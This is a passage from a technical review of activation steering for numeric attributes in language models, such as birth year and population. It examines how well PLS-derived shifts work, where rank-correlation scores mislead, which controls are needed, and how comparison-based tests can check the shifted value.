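where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ is just the mean difference. A smaller $\lambda$ gives less weight to dimensions in which members of the same class differ a lot, which usually makes it easier to tell the classes apart.

This family is closely related to the regressions used for birth years. If the target takes only two values, the sum $X^\top y$ that defines the first PLS direction is a multiple of $\Delta\mu$, and ridge regression gives the same family of directions as $w_\lambda$. Decreasing $\lambda$ therefore moves the direction from the mean difference, which is also the first PLS direction, towards the full regression direction.

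A longer push usually has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker matched the side effects of the directions before comparing them. They adjusted the length of each push until it changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. They then measured how much each push changed the model's preference for true answers or positive words.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. Across ten depths in each model, this held in 59 of 60 cases. The best probes could tell a "yes" example from a "no" example 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, steering along a direction near the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference.

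The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, that advantage disappeared in two of the models and shrank in the third. The best probe was still not the best direction for steering.

They explain most of this with a simple approximation, in which the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The directions at the probing end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with it (1 would mean the same direction), and the limit on side effects allowed them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. The approximation's predictions correlated with the measured steering curves at 0.91 or more in every case.

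The same thing happens in the four-person example. The full regression direction, $(4, -1)$, predicts every birth year exactly, but it includes a correction for profession. Multiplying it by the covariance of the activations removes the correction and gives $(1, 0)$, the first PLS direction. Sadeghi and Becker's result is therefore a reason to push along the first PLS direction rather than the full regression direction for birth years. The evidence is indirect, because they tested yes-or-no concepts and measured the size of the effect, not whether a number moved in order. They also didn't test later PLS components, which are outside their family of directions.

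Adding a direction is an unusual form of activation patching. The more common form copies an activation from another prompt, for example by giving Popper's tokens the activations recorded for someone born in 1957. The two methods can give different results. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) examines which number a model picks when any number would do. Steering had strong effects in some settings, but replacing an activation with one recorded under a different instruction or history transferred, on average, little of the difference in output. The median swap changed the probabilities by only 1 to 2 percentage points in total. The 2024 experiments include no comparable swap between people, so they don't show how much of the natural difference between two birth years passes through the edited activations.

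### Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui list Llama 2 13B's answers for six PLS components at 21 edit weights. The table shows every second weight, but the scores in its last row are based on all 21.

| Edit weight | Comp. 1 | Comp. 2 | Comp. 3 | Comp. 4 | Comp. 5 | Comp. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 1980 | 1980 | 2012 | 1929 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 1955 | 1955 | 1984 | 2012 | 1929 |
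| 0.6 | 1932 | 1955 | 1935 | 1958 | 1968 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1917 | 1958 | 1957 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1934 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1902 | 1887 | 1882 | 1902 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1902 | 1906 | 1887 | 1882 | 1901 |
| −0.6 | 1619 | 1902 | 1906 | 1887 | 1882 | 1906 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1902 | 1902 | 1887 | 1880 | 1906 |
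| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1902 | 1858 | 1880 | 1906 |
| Spearman | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

The paper's opening example, in which Popper's birth year moves to 1929, 1957 and 1968, matches component 5. This component has the highest score, although component 1 covaries most with birth year across the sample. In the four-person example, a later component only corrected the prediction and would have been useless for steering. But here components 4 and 5 move the year in better order than component 1, so they must do more than correct the prediction.

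Component 1 scores 0.91 even though the answer falls to 1619 and then returns to 1888 as the edit weight becomes more negative. A calculation with five of its rows shows why. In order of rising edit weight, from −0.8 to 0.8 in steps of 0.4, the years are 1888, 1619, 1902, 1932 and 1941. The ranks of the edit weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the ranks of the years are 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. With $d$ for the difference between the two ranks in each row and $n$ for the number of rows,

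$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9 .$$

If the model had answered 1887 instead of 1619, the ranks and the score would be the same, so a step of 269 years in the wrong direction lowers the score no more than a step of one year.

Ties, on the other hand, do lower the score. Component 2 gives 1902, 1902, 1902, 1930 and 1955 for the same five edit weights. The three equal years share the average rank 2, so the ranks are 2, 2, 2, 4, 5. With ties the short formula no longer holds exactly, and the score is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks:

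$$\rho = \frac{8}{\sqrt{10 \times 8}} \approx 0.89 .$$

Component 2 never moves the wrong way, yet it scores slightly lower than component 1, which does. The same is true of the full series, at 0.87 and 0.91. For any series that never moves the wrong way, the score depends only on the lengths $t$ of its runs of equal answers:

$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum (t^3 - t)}{n^3 - n}} .$$

Component 2 has runs of 13, 2 and 5 equal answers, which gives 0.87. An answer that switches just once, halfway through the edit weights, also scores 0.87. A score around 0.87 can therefore come from only two different answers, and doesn't show that the year changes gradually.

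Component 6 scores only 0.39, although its errors are smaller than component 1's. Apart from a single 1901, its answers are 1906 at the negative end, 1902 in the middle and 1929 at the positive end. The largest step in the wrong direction is five years, but six of the 21 edit weights give 1906, so many pairs of answers are in the wrong order. A report on steering should therefore give the largest reversal and the number of distinct answers as well as the correlation.

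### The population of Zittau

The unedited model gives a population of 40,000 for Zittau, a town in eastern Germany. Negative edit weights along the first population component lower this to 25,000, then 20,000, then 12,000. The first positive edit weight, 0.1, raises it to 10 million. The answer is 1.3 billion at weights from 0.2 to 0.4, and 7.5 billion from 0.5 upwards. It never falls as the edit weight rises, and the series scores 0.98, the same as Popper's best component.

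The steps are uneven. The whole negative half of the range divides the population by about 3, whereas the first positive step multiplies it by 250. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps reflect how the model splits numbers into tokens and how often certain numbers appear in training text. For example, 1.3 billion was once China's population and 7.5 billion the world's. They conclude that the activations are apparently ordered along this direction but not linear. The notation also changes from digits to a number followed by "million" or "billion", so the shift affects more than the choice of a single token.

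The regression may also be partly responsible. The colour scale in the paper's population plots goes up to 4.9 billion, so the data apparently included at least one entity that large. If a single entry of that size dominated the fit, the first PLS direction might run from towns towards continents, and pushing Zittau along it could well produce populations in the billions. Regressing on the logarithm of population would be a simple way to test this.

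### Averages over 100 entities

The examples of Popper and Zittau are more orderly than most. Heinzerling and Inui report the average score for nine properties, including three they added for this part of the study: area, inception (the year something was founded) and work period start (the year someone's career began).

| Property | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Work period start | 0.90 | 0.81 |
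| Elevation | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Birth year | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Death year | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Latitude | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Inception | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Population | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Area | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The average over properties given in the text is 0.65 for the 7B model and 0.85 for the 13B model. The nine individual scores average 0.66 for the 7B model, which roughly matches, but only 0.74 for the 13B model. The larger model's advantage therefore looks much smaller in the individual scores than in the summary, which will matter when comparing these scores with side effects on other properties.

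The paper also doesn't specify which component each average uses. Popper's scores range from 0.39 to 0.98 depending on the component, so the choice could make a large difference. If the researchers picked the best component using the same 100 entities, the averages are somewhat too high. The paper doesn't specify how it handles answers that never change, either. The Spearman correlation of a constant series is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero. Counting such a series as zero lowers the average, while leaving it out makes the method look more reliable than it is.

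Elevation gave the most surprising result, with by far the worst fit of the six original properties ($R^2$ of 0.43 in the 13B model) but the second-best steering score. The other five are in the expected order, with birth year best on both measures, followed by death year, latitude, and finally population and longitude. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found a similar pattern for yes-or-no behaviours, where steering tended to work better when the two kinds of example were further apart along the steering direction.

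The direction can be about right even when the fit is poor. If the model's elevation answers contain a lot of random error, no direction can predict them well, which limits $R^2$. But random errors tend to cancel in the sum $X^\top y$ over a thousand places, so they affect the direction less. Alternatively, shifts in many different directions might raise an elevation answer, in which case the high score is no evidence that the regression found anything specific to elevation.

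Longitude has its own problem because it wraps around. A place pushed east past 180 degrees should reappear at −180, which would count as a huge step in the wrong direction when computing the correlation. Heinzerling and Inui mention this but defend including longitude because it is ordered almost everywhere. The low score for population is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that the search for the best layer and tokens used only birth year, although elevation did well with the same layer and tokens.

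An edit can also move an attribute much further in one direction than the other, which the averages don't show. Component 5 moves Popper's birth year up by 110 years but down by only 22, and component 2 doesn't move it down at all. This seems to be common. In the 13B model's plot of average changes in birth year, the axis is marked from 0 to 150 years, with no marks below zero, so positive edit weights apparently moved birth years much further than negative ones did. The size of the effect also varies greatly between models, with plotted changes in elevation reaching thousands of metres for Llama 2 13B but staying below 100 metres for Falcon 7B.

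### Newer models

The four models in these experiments all date from 2023, and much larger and more capable ones have since replaced them. The evidence for newer models is indirect. AlQuabeh and colleagues fitted PLS components to birth years and populations in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. These components would be natural candidates for repeating the experiment, but the fit alone doesn't show that a shift along them would change the answer. Sadeghi and Becker show that adding a direction still changes the output of models from 2024 to 2026, but for truthfulness and sentiment rather than numbers.

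Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in doing so they could recover the original birth year from other tokens and correct the shifted one. Repeating the procedure on such a model and comparing the results fairly with the 2024 scores would therefore require switching this reasoning off. A second run with reasoning on would show whether the model still answers with the shifted year.

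## Checking that the success is real

For birth year in Llama 2 13B, Heinzerling and Inui report an average rank correlation of 0.84 between the edit weight and the model's answer, so the answers usually rise with the weight. Several things could produce such a score without the model treating Popper as someone born later. The shift might be so large that one of the same size in almost any direction would disturb the answer, or it might favour larger numbers whatever the question asks. The correlation alone doesn't reveal these problems, but a researcher can easily check for signs of most of them.

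### Answers in order but out of range

No two places differ by more than 180 degrees in latitude or 360 in longitude. In Heinzerling and Inui's plots of average changes for Llama 2 13B, the latitude axis extends to 600 degrees and the longitude axis to 14,000. For Llama 2 7B, the latitude axis extends to 10,000 degrees and the elevation axis to 15,000 metres, compared with Everest's 8,849. The axes have to fit a band of one standard deviation around each average, so the averages may be below these limits, but changes this large can't correspond to places on Earth. Falcon's coordinates change by at most about 40 degrees.

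Llama 2 13B still scores 0.76 for latitude, because the score measures whether the answers rise in order, as 50, 500 and 5,000 degrees do. The plots don't show how common the impossible answers are. One answer of 100,000 degrees raises the average over 100 places by 1,000 degrees, so a few could account for most of the effect. Some might be recording errors, since a program that loses the decimal point in 47.32 records a latitude of 4,732.

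Three extra measures would clear this up. The simplest is the share of answers from which the program can extract a number. It should be reported separately for each edit weight, because parsing failures probably cluster at the largest and smallest weights, and leaving them out would make the method look better than it is.

The next check is the share of answers that are plausible, meaning within limits the researcher sets before the experiment. Latitude and longitude have natural limits, and 40 million would be a generous upper limit for a town's population. In the published series for Zittau, the correlation is 0.98, but nine of the 21 edit weights give 1.3 or 7.5 billion people, so only 57% of the answers are plausible. The correlation over the 12 plausible answers alone is still 0.97, so the order in this series doesn't depend on the implausible ones. The average changes in population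 almost certainly do, judging by the axis of their plot, which extends to 4 billion.

The third measure is the slope, the change in the answer per unit of edit weight. The median of the slopes between all pairs of edit weights is a good estimate, because one extreme answer hardly affects it. For populations, the slope should be in powers of ten. The answers for Zittau change far more with positive edit weights than with negative ones, so each half of the range needs its own slope.

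The regression gives a value to compare with the slope. In the four-person example, a one-unit difference in score on the first component corresponded to a difference of 8.3 years between people. If adding one unit to an activation also moves the answer by about eight years, the later layers respond to the direction at roughly the rate found among real people. If it moves the answer by 400 years, the shift probably does something other than move a person along a timeline. This comparison requires edit weights in their original units, not the rescaled ones in the published tables.

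### Shifts too long to be natural

A shift can also change the answer by pushing the activation much further than any ordinary prompt would. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve measured how far successful steering can push activations beyond their natural range. They studied function vectors, which are built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens) over prompts that demonstrate a task. They used a Qwen model for putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model for translating English into Spanish.

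Each test began with a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers, such as "dog" paired with the Spanish for "cat", so it no longer demonstrated the task. Adding the function vector at one layer made the correct answer more likely. For comparison, Shih and colleagues copied in the final token's activations from the unshuffled prompt, at that layer and every later one. The function vector had 54% of the effect of this copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

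The steering worked, but it didn't recreate the state that the models normally reach at the layer where the vectors were added. At that layer, the activations for the shuffled and unshuffled prompts typically differed by a length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The vectors had lengths of 210.8 and 20.2, 77 and 26 times as long. When shortened to the natural length, they achieved less than 2% of the reference effect. Copying the natural activation at that one layer also had almost no effect.

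The study covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there, so it doesn't show how common such lengths are. The birth-year shifts are probably much closer to the natural scale, because Heinzerling and Inui took the range of edit weights from the training data. A rough calculation supports this. If the software divided each of the 5,120 dimensions by its standard deviation, the activations for two people are typically about $\sqrt{2 \times 5120} \approx 101$ apart. Scores on the first birth-year component reach about 20, so the longest shift along a direction of length one is about a fifth of that distance.

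However, if the procedure adds the shift in each of the five layers, the total could approach 100. That is still an ordinary distance between two people, but all of it lies along one direction, and it extends about five times as far as the most extreme person in the sample. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore measure the total displacement after the last edited layer and compare it with the distance between two people and the spread of their scores.

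Comparing models requires a common unit too. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris, and set the dose as a fraction $c$ of the activation's own length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat d,$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\hat d$ is the steering direction scaled to length one. Without this adjustment, the same nominal strength displaced the activation by anything from 12% to 27% of its length across the Qwen3 models. In these raw units, larger models appeared easier to steer. With the adjusted dose, and with the layer and strength chosen on different concepts from those used for scoring, the trend was no longer statistically significant, though a moderate one remained possible.

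The trend also lost its significance when Wu and colleagues kept the raw units and fixed layer but changed how they measured the effect, so the units can't be the whole explanation. They conclude that several choices together produced the apparent trend, and that correcting any one of them was enough to remove it.

They also found that the effect of steering rose with its strength, peaked at a low or intermediate strength, then fell as the output deteriorated. They measured the probability of words related to the concept rather than a numeric output, but if birth years behave similarly, they will follow the edit weight in the middle of a wide range and not at its ends. The correlation will then depend on the range the researcher chooses. Researchers can solve this by choosing the range, the layer and the PLS component on one group of people and scoring them on another.

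Comparisons between the four 2024 models are somewhat uncertain because Heinzerling and Inui chose the depth using only one of them. In Wu and colleagues' study, using a fixed depth and strength gave erratic differences between models, which mostly disappeared when each model had its own settings. Falcon's small changes in elevation might therefore reflect a poor choice of layer or steering that was too weak, rather than a weaker representation.

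### The missing random-direction control

Heinzerling and Inui report controls for the regression but none for the shifts, so it is unclear how much of the 0.84 depends on the fitted direction and how much a shift of the same length in any direction would achieve. This matters most for elevation, where the fit was poor but the steering score was high.

The basic control repeats the experiment along random directions, with the same lengths, layers, tokens and entities. Reversing a direction reverses the order of the model's answers, so a direction that scores 0.3 scores −0.3 when reversed. The average score over many random directions is therefore close to zero, however strongly each one moves the answer. PLS uses the training data to fix the sign of its directions, so for a fair comparison the researcher should also choose each random direction's sign on the training entities, then score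 it on the held-out ones.

Comparing the fitted direction with 19 random ones is enough for a simple test, because a direction no better than random would beat all 19 only one time in 20. The 19 random directions require 152,000 answers at 8,000 per direction, but only 10,450 if the test uses 50 people and 11 edit weights.

Outperforming random directions is an easy test to pass, however. In 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.014 with any given direction, so a random shift of length 20 moves the activation by only about 0.3 along the birth-year direction. It also moves the activation little along most other directions that the later layers respond to. In Shih and colleagues' experiments on Qwen, a random direction of the same length achieved 18% of the reference effect, compared with 54% for the function vector. But three other directions derived from the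 model's activations, including another task's function vector, achieved 61 to 67%. In Llama, none of the comparison directions exceeded 9%, while the function vector achieved 82%. A random control alone would therefore have made both function vectors look specific, when only Llama's was.

A better control for birth years is the direction that PLS finds when the years are shuffled among the people. This direction is a weighted sum of real activations, so it lies where activations vary, but it has no systematic link to birth year. Heinzerling and Inui already fitted such regressions for their $R^2$ control, so the only remaining step is to shift activations along the resulting directions. If these directions scored 0.7, the score of 0.84 would be unimpressive, whereas a score of 0.1 would be strong evidence that the fitted direction matters. The measurements of side effects provide a further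 control, namely the directions fitted to other properties.

### Straight shifts and curved paths

Even a shift of natural length in a well-chosen direction can lead to an activation that the model never produces. This happens if the activations for successive values lie along a curve, because a straight line between two points on a curve doesn't follow the curve.

Suppose people born in 1900, 1930 and 1960 have activations $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, which lie on a semicircle. The first dimension rises evenly with birth year, so PLS finds the direction $(1, 0)$ and predicts every year exactly. But adding $(1, 0)$ to the activation for 1900 gives $(0, 0)$, the centre of the circle, rather than the activation for 1930. The point $(0, 0)$ is equally far from all three activations, and the model might answer anything there, even though $R^2$ is 1.

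Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. Their questions asked for weekdays, months, letters or ages, for example "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions with PCA, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. (A manifold is a curve or surface of this kind, in any number of dimensions.) To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with points along a path between the two averages $h_0$ and $h_1$. The straight path is

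$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The curved path is

$$\pi_{\text{m}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big), \qquad u_i = s^{-1}(h_i).$$

Here $s$ turns a position along the curve into an activation, and $s^{-1}$ does the reverse. The formula interpolates evenly between the positions of the two endpoints and converts each intermediate position into an activation. In the semicircle example, the halfway point between 1900 and 1960 is $(0, 0)$ on the straight path and $(0, 1)$, the activation for 1930, on the curved path.

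Along the curved path, the probability moved steadily from one answer to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight path, it often jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any valid answer. The team also scored each path by adding up how far the output probabilities along it strayed from those the model produces without steering, so a lower score means more natural outputs.

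| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the straight path scored 2.8 times as high. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the other direction, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths were closer to the fitted curve than straight lines were. Of the four tasks, agreement was weakest for ages, the task most like birth years, with an $R^2$ of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

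This is good evidence that long straight shifts can pass through abnormal states, but it doesn't show that birth-year shifts do. The experiments edited layer 28 of 32, where the model has nearly finished computing the answer, whereas Heinzerling and Inui edited names about 30% of the way through. A short enough step along a curve is also nearly straight, so shifts of a decade or two may be safe even if a shift of a century isn't.

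The 2024 results contain hints of curvature. PLS needed several components to predict a single number, which would happen if the values lay along a curve, but also if PLS had to correct for other attributes. Zittau's sudden jumps look rather like teleportation, though common numbers in the training text could also explain them. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that shifts along one direction are too simple, and suggest that editing several dimensions might give more precise control.

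A direct test would average the activations of people born in each decade and check whether the averages bend. If they do, simply replacing Popper's activation with a point on the curve would erase everything else about him. Adding the difference between two points on the curve would preserve it:

$$x' = x + s(u') - s(u),$$

where $u$ is the position for his original birth year and $u'$ the position for the new one. If the large jumps disappear with this shift, the straight path probably caused them. If the model still jumps between the same few round numbers, their frequency in the training text is the better explanation.

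### Later births or larger numbers?

Even if the shift produces a smooth, plausible series of answers from 1902 to 1957, it might make the model treat Popper as born later, or it might make the model favour larger numbers in its answer. We can't tell which from the original question, because a later birth year is also a larger number.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, faced a similar ambiguity with multiple-choice questions. They asked four models whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given situation. From the activations just before the answer, they built directions that favoured one judgment over another, such as "expected" over "taboo". They then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. After this change, a direction that favoured "expected" should favour that answer's new letter if it controls the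 judgment, but still favour C if it controls the letter.

The shifts mostly kept favouring the same letters after the letters were assigned to different judgments. Before the reassignment, the shift raised the log-probability of the favoured answer relative to its alternative by an average of 4.63. With A for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal", it still raised the originally favoured letters by 3.00, while its effect on the favoured judgments was −0.33, both after subtracting the effect of random directions. The effect on the letters was larger than the effect on the judgments in all five possible reassignments. Shih and colleagues also report that when they changed the answer labels, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them.

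The result doesn't hold in every test. In a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen followed the judgment more than the letter. On another dataset, in which models rated actions as bad, ok or good, the four models taken together followed the meaning under every reassignment.

Two further findings are somewhat reassuring for birth years. When Gao and colleagues built the direction from activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the effect on the letters fell by 98%. The preference for letters over judgments was also absent halfway through the model and appeared only in later layers. Birth-year shifts act early, on the name, before the model processes the instruction about the answer's format. But the words "In what year was" come before the name, so the activation may already reflect the kind of number the question requires.

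A reverse-coded question would test this for numbers. The proposed question is "How many years before 2000 was he born?", for which a later birth requires a smaller answer. No published result for this test is available, but the hypotheses predict clearly different answers. Suppose a shift changes Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1957 when the question asks for the year. Without the shift, the correct answer to the reversed question is 98.

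| What the shift controls | Reversed answer after the same shift |
|---|---|
| A later birth | Falls from 98 to about 43 |
| Larger numbers in general | Rises above 98 |
| The specific answer "1957" | Becomes 1957, or stops making sense |
| Something used only when the question asks for a year | Stays at 98 |

"How many years before 2000 was Karl Popper born?" has different text before the name than the original question does, so the name's activation would differ too. Both prompts should start with the name: "Karl Popper. In what year was he born?" and "Karl Popper. How many years before 2000 was he born?" The name's activation is then identical in both, and so is the shifted activation. The researcher would first have to confirm that the direction still works with this wording.

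The result may well be mixed. Let $b$ be the part of the shift that makes the birth later and $m$ the part that makes any answer larger, both in years. If the two parts simply add, the changes in the two answers are

$$\Delta_{\text{year}} = b + m, \qquad \Delta_{\text{reversed}} = -b + m.$$

If the birth year rises by 55 and the reversed answer falls by 35, then $b = 45$ and $m = 10$. This assumes that the general push adds the same amount to a year near 1900 as to a count near 100. That may be wrong, so the signs of $b$ and $m$ are more reliable than their exact values.

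The model must also be able to do the subtraction. Gao and colleagues checked that their models could use the reassigned letters correctly, and repeated the main analysis on questions the models answered correctly under every assignment. Likewise, this test should include only people for whom the unshifted model answers both questions correctly, and only shifts that keep the birth year before 2000. For latitude, the question "How many degrees from the North Pole is it?" reverses the scale in the same way.

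### A short checklist

Before calling a numeric shift a success, a researcher should:

1. Choose the layer, component, sign and range of edit weights on one group of entities, and score them on another.
2. Report the slope, the share of parsed answers and the share of plausible answers alongside the correlation.
3. Compare the total length of the shift with natural differences between entities.
4. Repeat the experiment along at least 19 random directions, and along directions fitted to shuffled values.
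5. Check whether the average activations for successive values bend, and if they do, try a curved shift.
6. Ask a reverse-coded question and check that the answer moves the opposite way.

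## Testing whether the shifted value changes comparisons

Suppose steering changes the birth year a model gives for Lionel Messi from 1987 to 1980. The model may treat Messi as someone born in 1980, or it may only write a different number when asked for his birth year. A comparison question can help distinguish these cases. Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985, so the correct answer to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" is yes. If the model treats Messi as born in 1980, it should answer no.

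A comparison is a stronger test than a direct question about the birth year because the answer contains no number, so a shift that only favours smaller numbers in the output can't produce it. The model also has to use the shifted value together with another person's. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model may answer some comparisons without using birth years.

### Shifting a name inside a comparison

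In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2025), El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, including Heinzerling and Inui, ran this kind of test on the instruction-tuned versions of three open models. They tested Llama 3 8B on birth year, death year and latitude, and Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on birth year only.

The researchers took 5,000 entities from Wikidata, asked Llama for each one's numeric value, and discarded those it got wrong. They then built 5,000 yes-or-no questions about pairs of the remaining entities. They tried ten wordings of every question, and the table gives Llama's accuracy with the best wording.

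| Property | States the value correctly | Answers the comparison correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 72.3% | 75.6% |
| Death year | 67.0% | 74.8% |
| Latitude (to the whole degree) | 72.0% | 56.0% |

Llama could state both values in every pair, so recalling and comparing them should have given nearly perfect scores. Instead it got a quarter of the questions about years wrong and did little better than chance on latitude. Accuracy on birth years also ranged from 50.0% to 75.6% depending on the wording.

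El-Shangiti and colleagues fitted the regression only on comparisons the model had answered correctly. They saved the activation at the last token of each name and used PLS with five components. The $R^2$ exceeded 0.8 for all three properties in Llama and for birth year in the other two models.

They then left the first name alone and shifted the last token of the second name along the first PLS component, one layer at a time. They derived the edit weight from that component and acknowledge that they didn't explore how sensitive the results are to the weight. They also don't report by how many years the shift would change the answer to a direct question.

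Their measure, the effect of intervention (EI), is the share of answers that change:

$$\text{EI} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(Q_i) \neq f'(Q_i)\big].$$

Here $f(Q_i)$ is the answer to question $i$ without the shift, $f'(Q_i)$ is the answer with it, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise.

For birth and death years in Llama, the PLS direction flipped clearly more answers than a random direction. The effect fell to zero after about the first half of the layers. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, it peaked around layer 11 and disappeared around layer 16. In Qwen, which has 28, it had two peaks of similar height, around layers 3 and 12, and stopped abruptly around layer 16.

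For latitude, the gap between the PLS direction and the random one was much narrower. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that the direction may not matter for this property, or that the result reflects Llama's nearly random answers. The second explanation could account for most of the narrowing, because changing the latitude can't predictably change an answer that was a guess. If Llama either works out the answer or guesses evenly between yes and no, 56% accuracy means that it works out only 12% of the answers and guesses another 44% correctly. Almost four in five of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, compared with about a third for birth year.

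Yet latitude was about as readable from the activations as birth year was. Llama could barely use it to compare two places.

### Counting only the flips that should happen

EI counts every changed answer, including changes that contradict the shift. The footballers' birth years, 1985 and 1987, show which changes should count as successes.

| Question | Shift to the second person | Correct answer before and after | Should it flip? |
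|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cristiano born before Messi? | Messi, 1987 to 1997 | Yes, yes | No |
| Was Cristiano born before Messi? | Messi, 1987 to 1986 | Yes, yes | No |
| Was Cristiano born before Messi? | Messi, 1987 to 1977 | Yes, no | Yes |
| Was Messi born before Cristiano? | Cristiano, 1985 to 1995 | No, yes | Yes |
| Was Messi born before Cristiano? | Cristiano, 1985 to 1975 | No, no | No |

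If Messi's birth year is shifted to exactly 1985, the two years are equal and can't determine the answer, so the researcher should leave that case out. Near-ties are also poor test cases, because Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* that accuracy dropped sharply when two quantities were almost equal.

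Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the birth years the model outputs for the two people, and let $\delta$ be the change the shift makes to the second year. The answer to "Was the first born before the second?" should then be yes if $q_1 < q_2 + \delta$ and no if $q_1 > q_2 + \delta$. Let $H$ be the share of answers that flip among those that should, and $F$ the share that flip among those that shouldn't. The signed score is $H - F$, which is 1 if exactly the predicted answers flip and 0 if the flips are unrelated to the prediction.

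Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions, of which the model answers 50 with yes and 50 with no, and then tries to make every second person much younger. All 50 "no" answers should flip, and none of the "yes" answers should. Three very different shifts could give the same EI:

| What the shift does | "No" answers flipped | "Yes" answers flipped | EI | $H - F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually makes the birth later | 40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
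| Disturbs the answers at random | 20 | 20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Usually makes the birth earlier | 0 | 40 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

The random-direction control only partly solves this. A shift along the birth-year direction might erase the model's information about when Messi was born, or push the encoded year far outside any sensible range, so that the model answers at random. That would flip about half the answers, while a random direction that left the birth year alone would flip few. The PLS direction would then flip more answers than the control without having changed Messi's encoded birth year to any particular year.

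The signed score also has a weakness, because a shift that makes the model answer "yes" to everything would flip all 50 "no" answers and score a perfect 1. Repeating the test with a negative edit weight exposes this. The "yes" answers should then flip but don't, so the score is −1 and the two scores average zero. Reversing the sign doesn't help if positive weights favour "yes" and negative weights favour "no". Asking "Was Cristiano born *after* Messi?" exposes that bias, because a later birth year for Messi now requires a "no".

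Answers in the wrong format also need separate treatment. Qwen's accuracy on birth-year comparisons was below 10% for four of the ten wordings. Guessing would give about 50%, so Qwen was probably not answering with the words it was told to use. If a change from "No" to some other text counts as a flip, EI is too high.

### Shifting the birth year or the answer

The second name poses a further problem. The model processes it after the first, so the activation there can contain the result of the comparison as well as the person's birth year.

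Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues found this problem with written numbers in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). They gave Qwen2.5 7B prompts such as "The maximum of 3 and 10 is" and looked for directions that control the answer. At the second number, the direction they learned partly encoded which number was larger, not just the second number's value, so they used a principal component instead. A birth-year regression could have the same problem. People born later are more often the younger of a pair, so a signal for "the second person is younger" would help predict the birth year. Pushing along the fitted direction might then change the answer directly without changing Messi's birth year.

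Shifting the first item avoids this, since the model hasn't yet processed the item it will be compared with. Hindupur and colleagues ran the model on 60 and 10, then on 3 and 10, and copied the first number's activation from the first run into the second, but only along one direction. If that direction holds the value used in the comparison, the model should treat the first number as the larger one and answer 3. On held-out examples with two-digit numbers, copying along a direction in layer 13 gave the predicted answer 94% of the time. The model answered 3, not 60, so the copying changed the value used in the comparison but not the number the model wrote.

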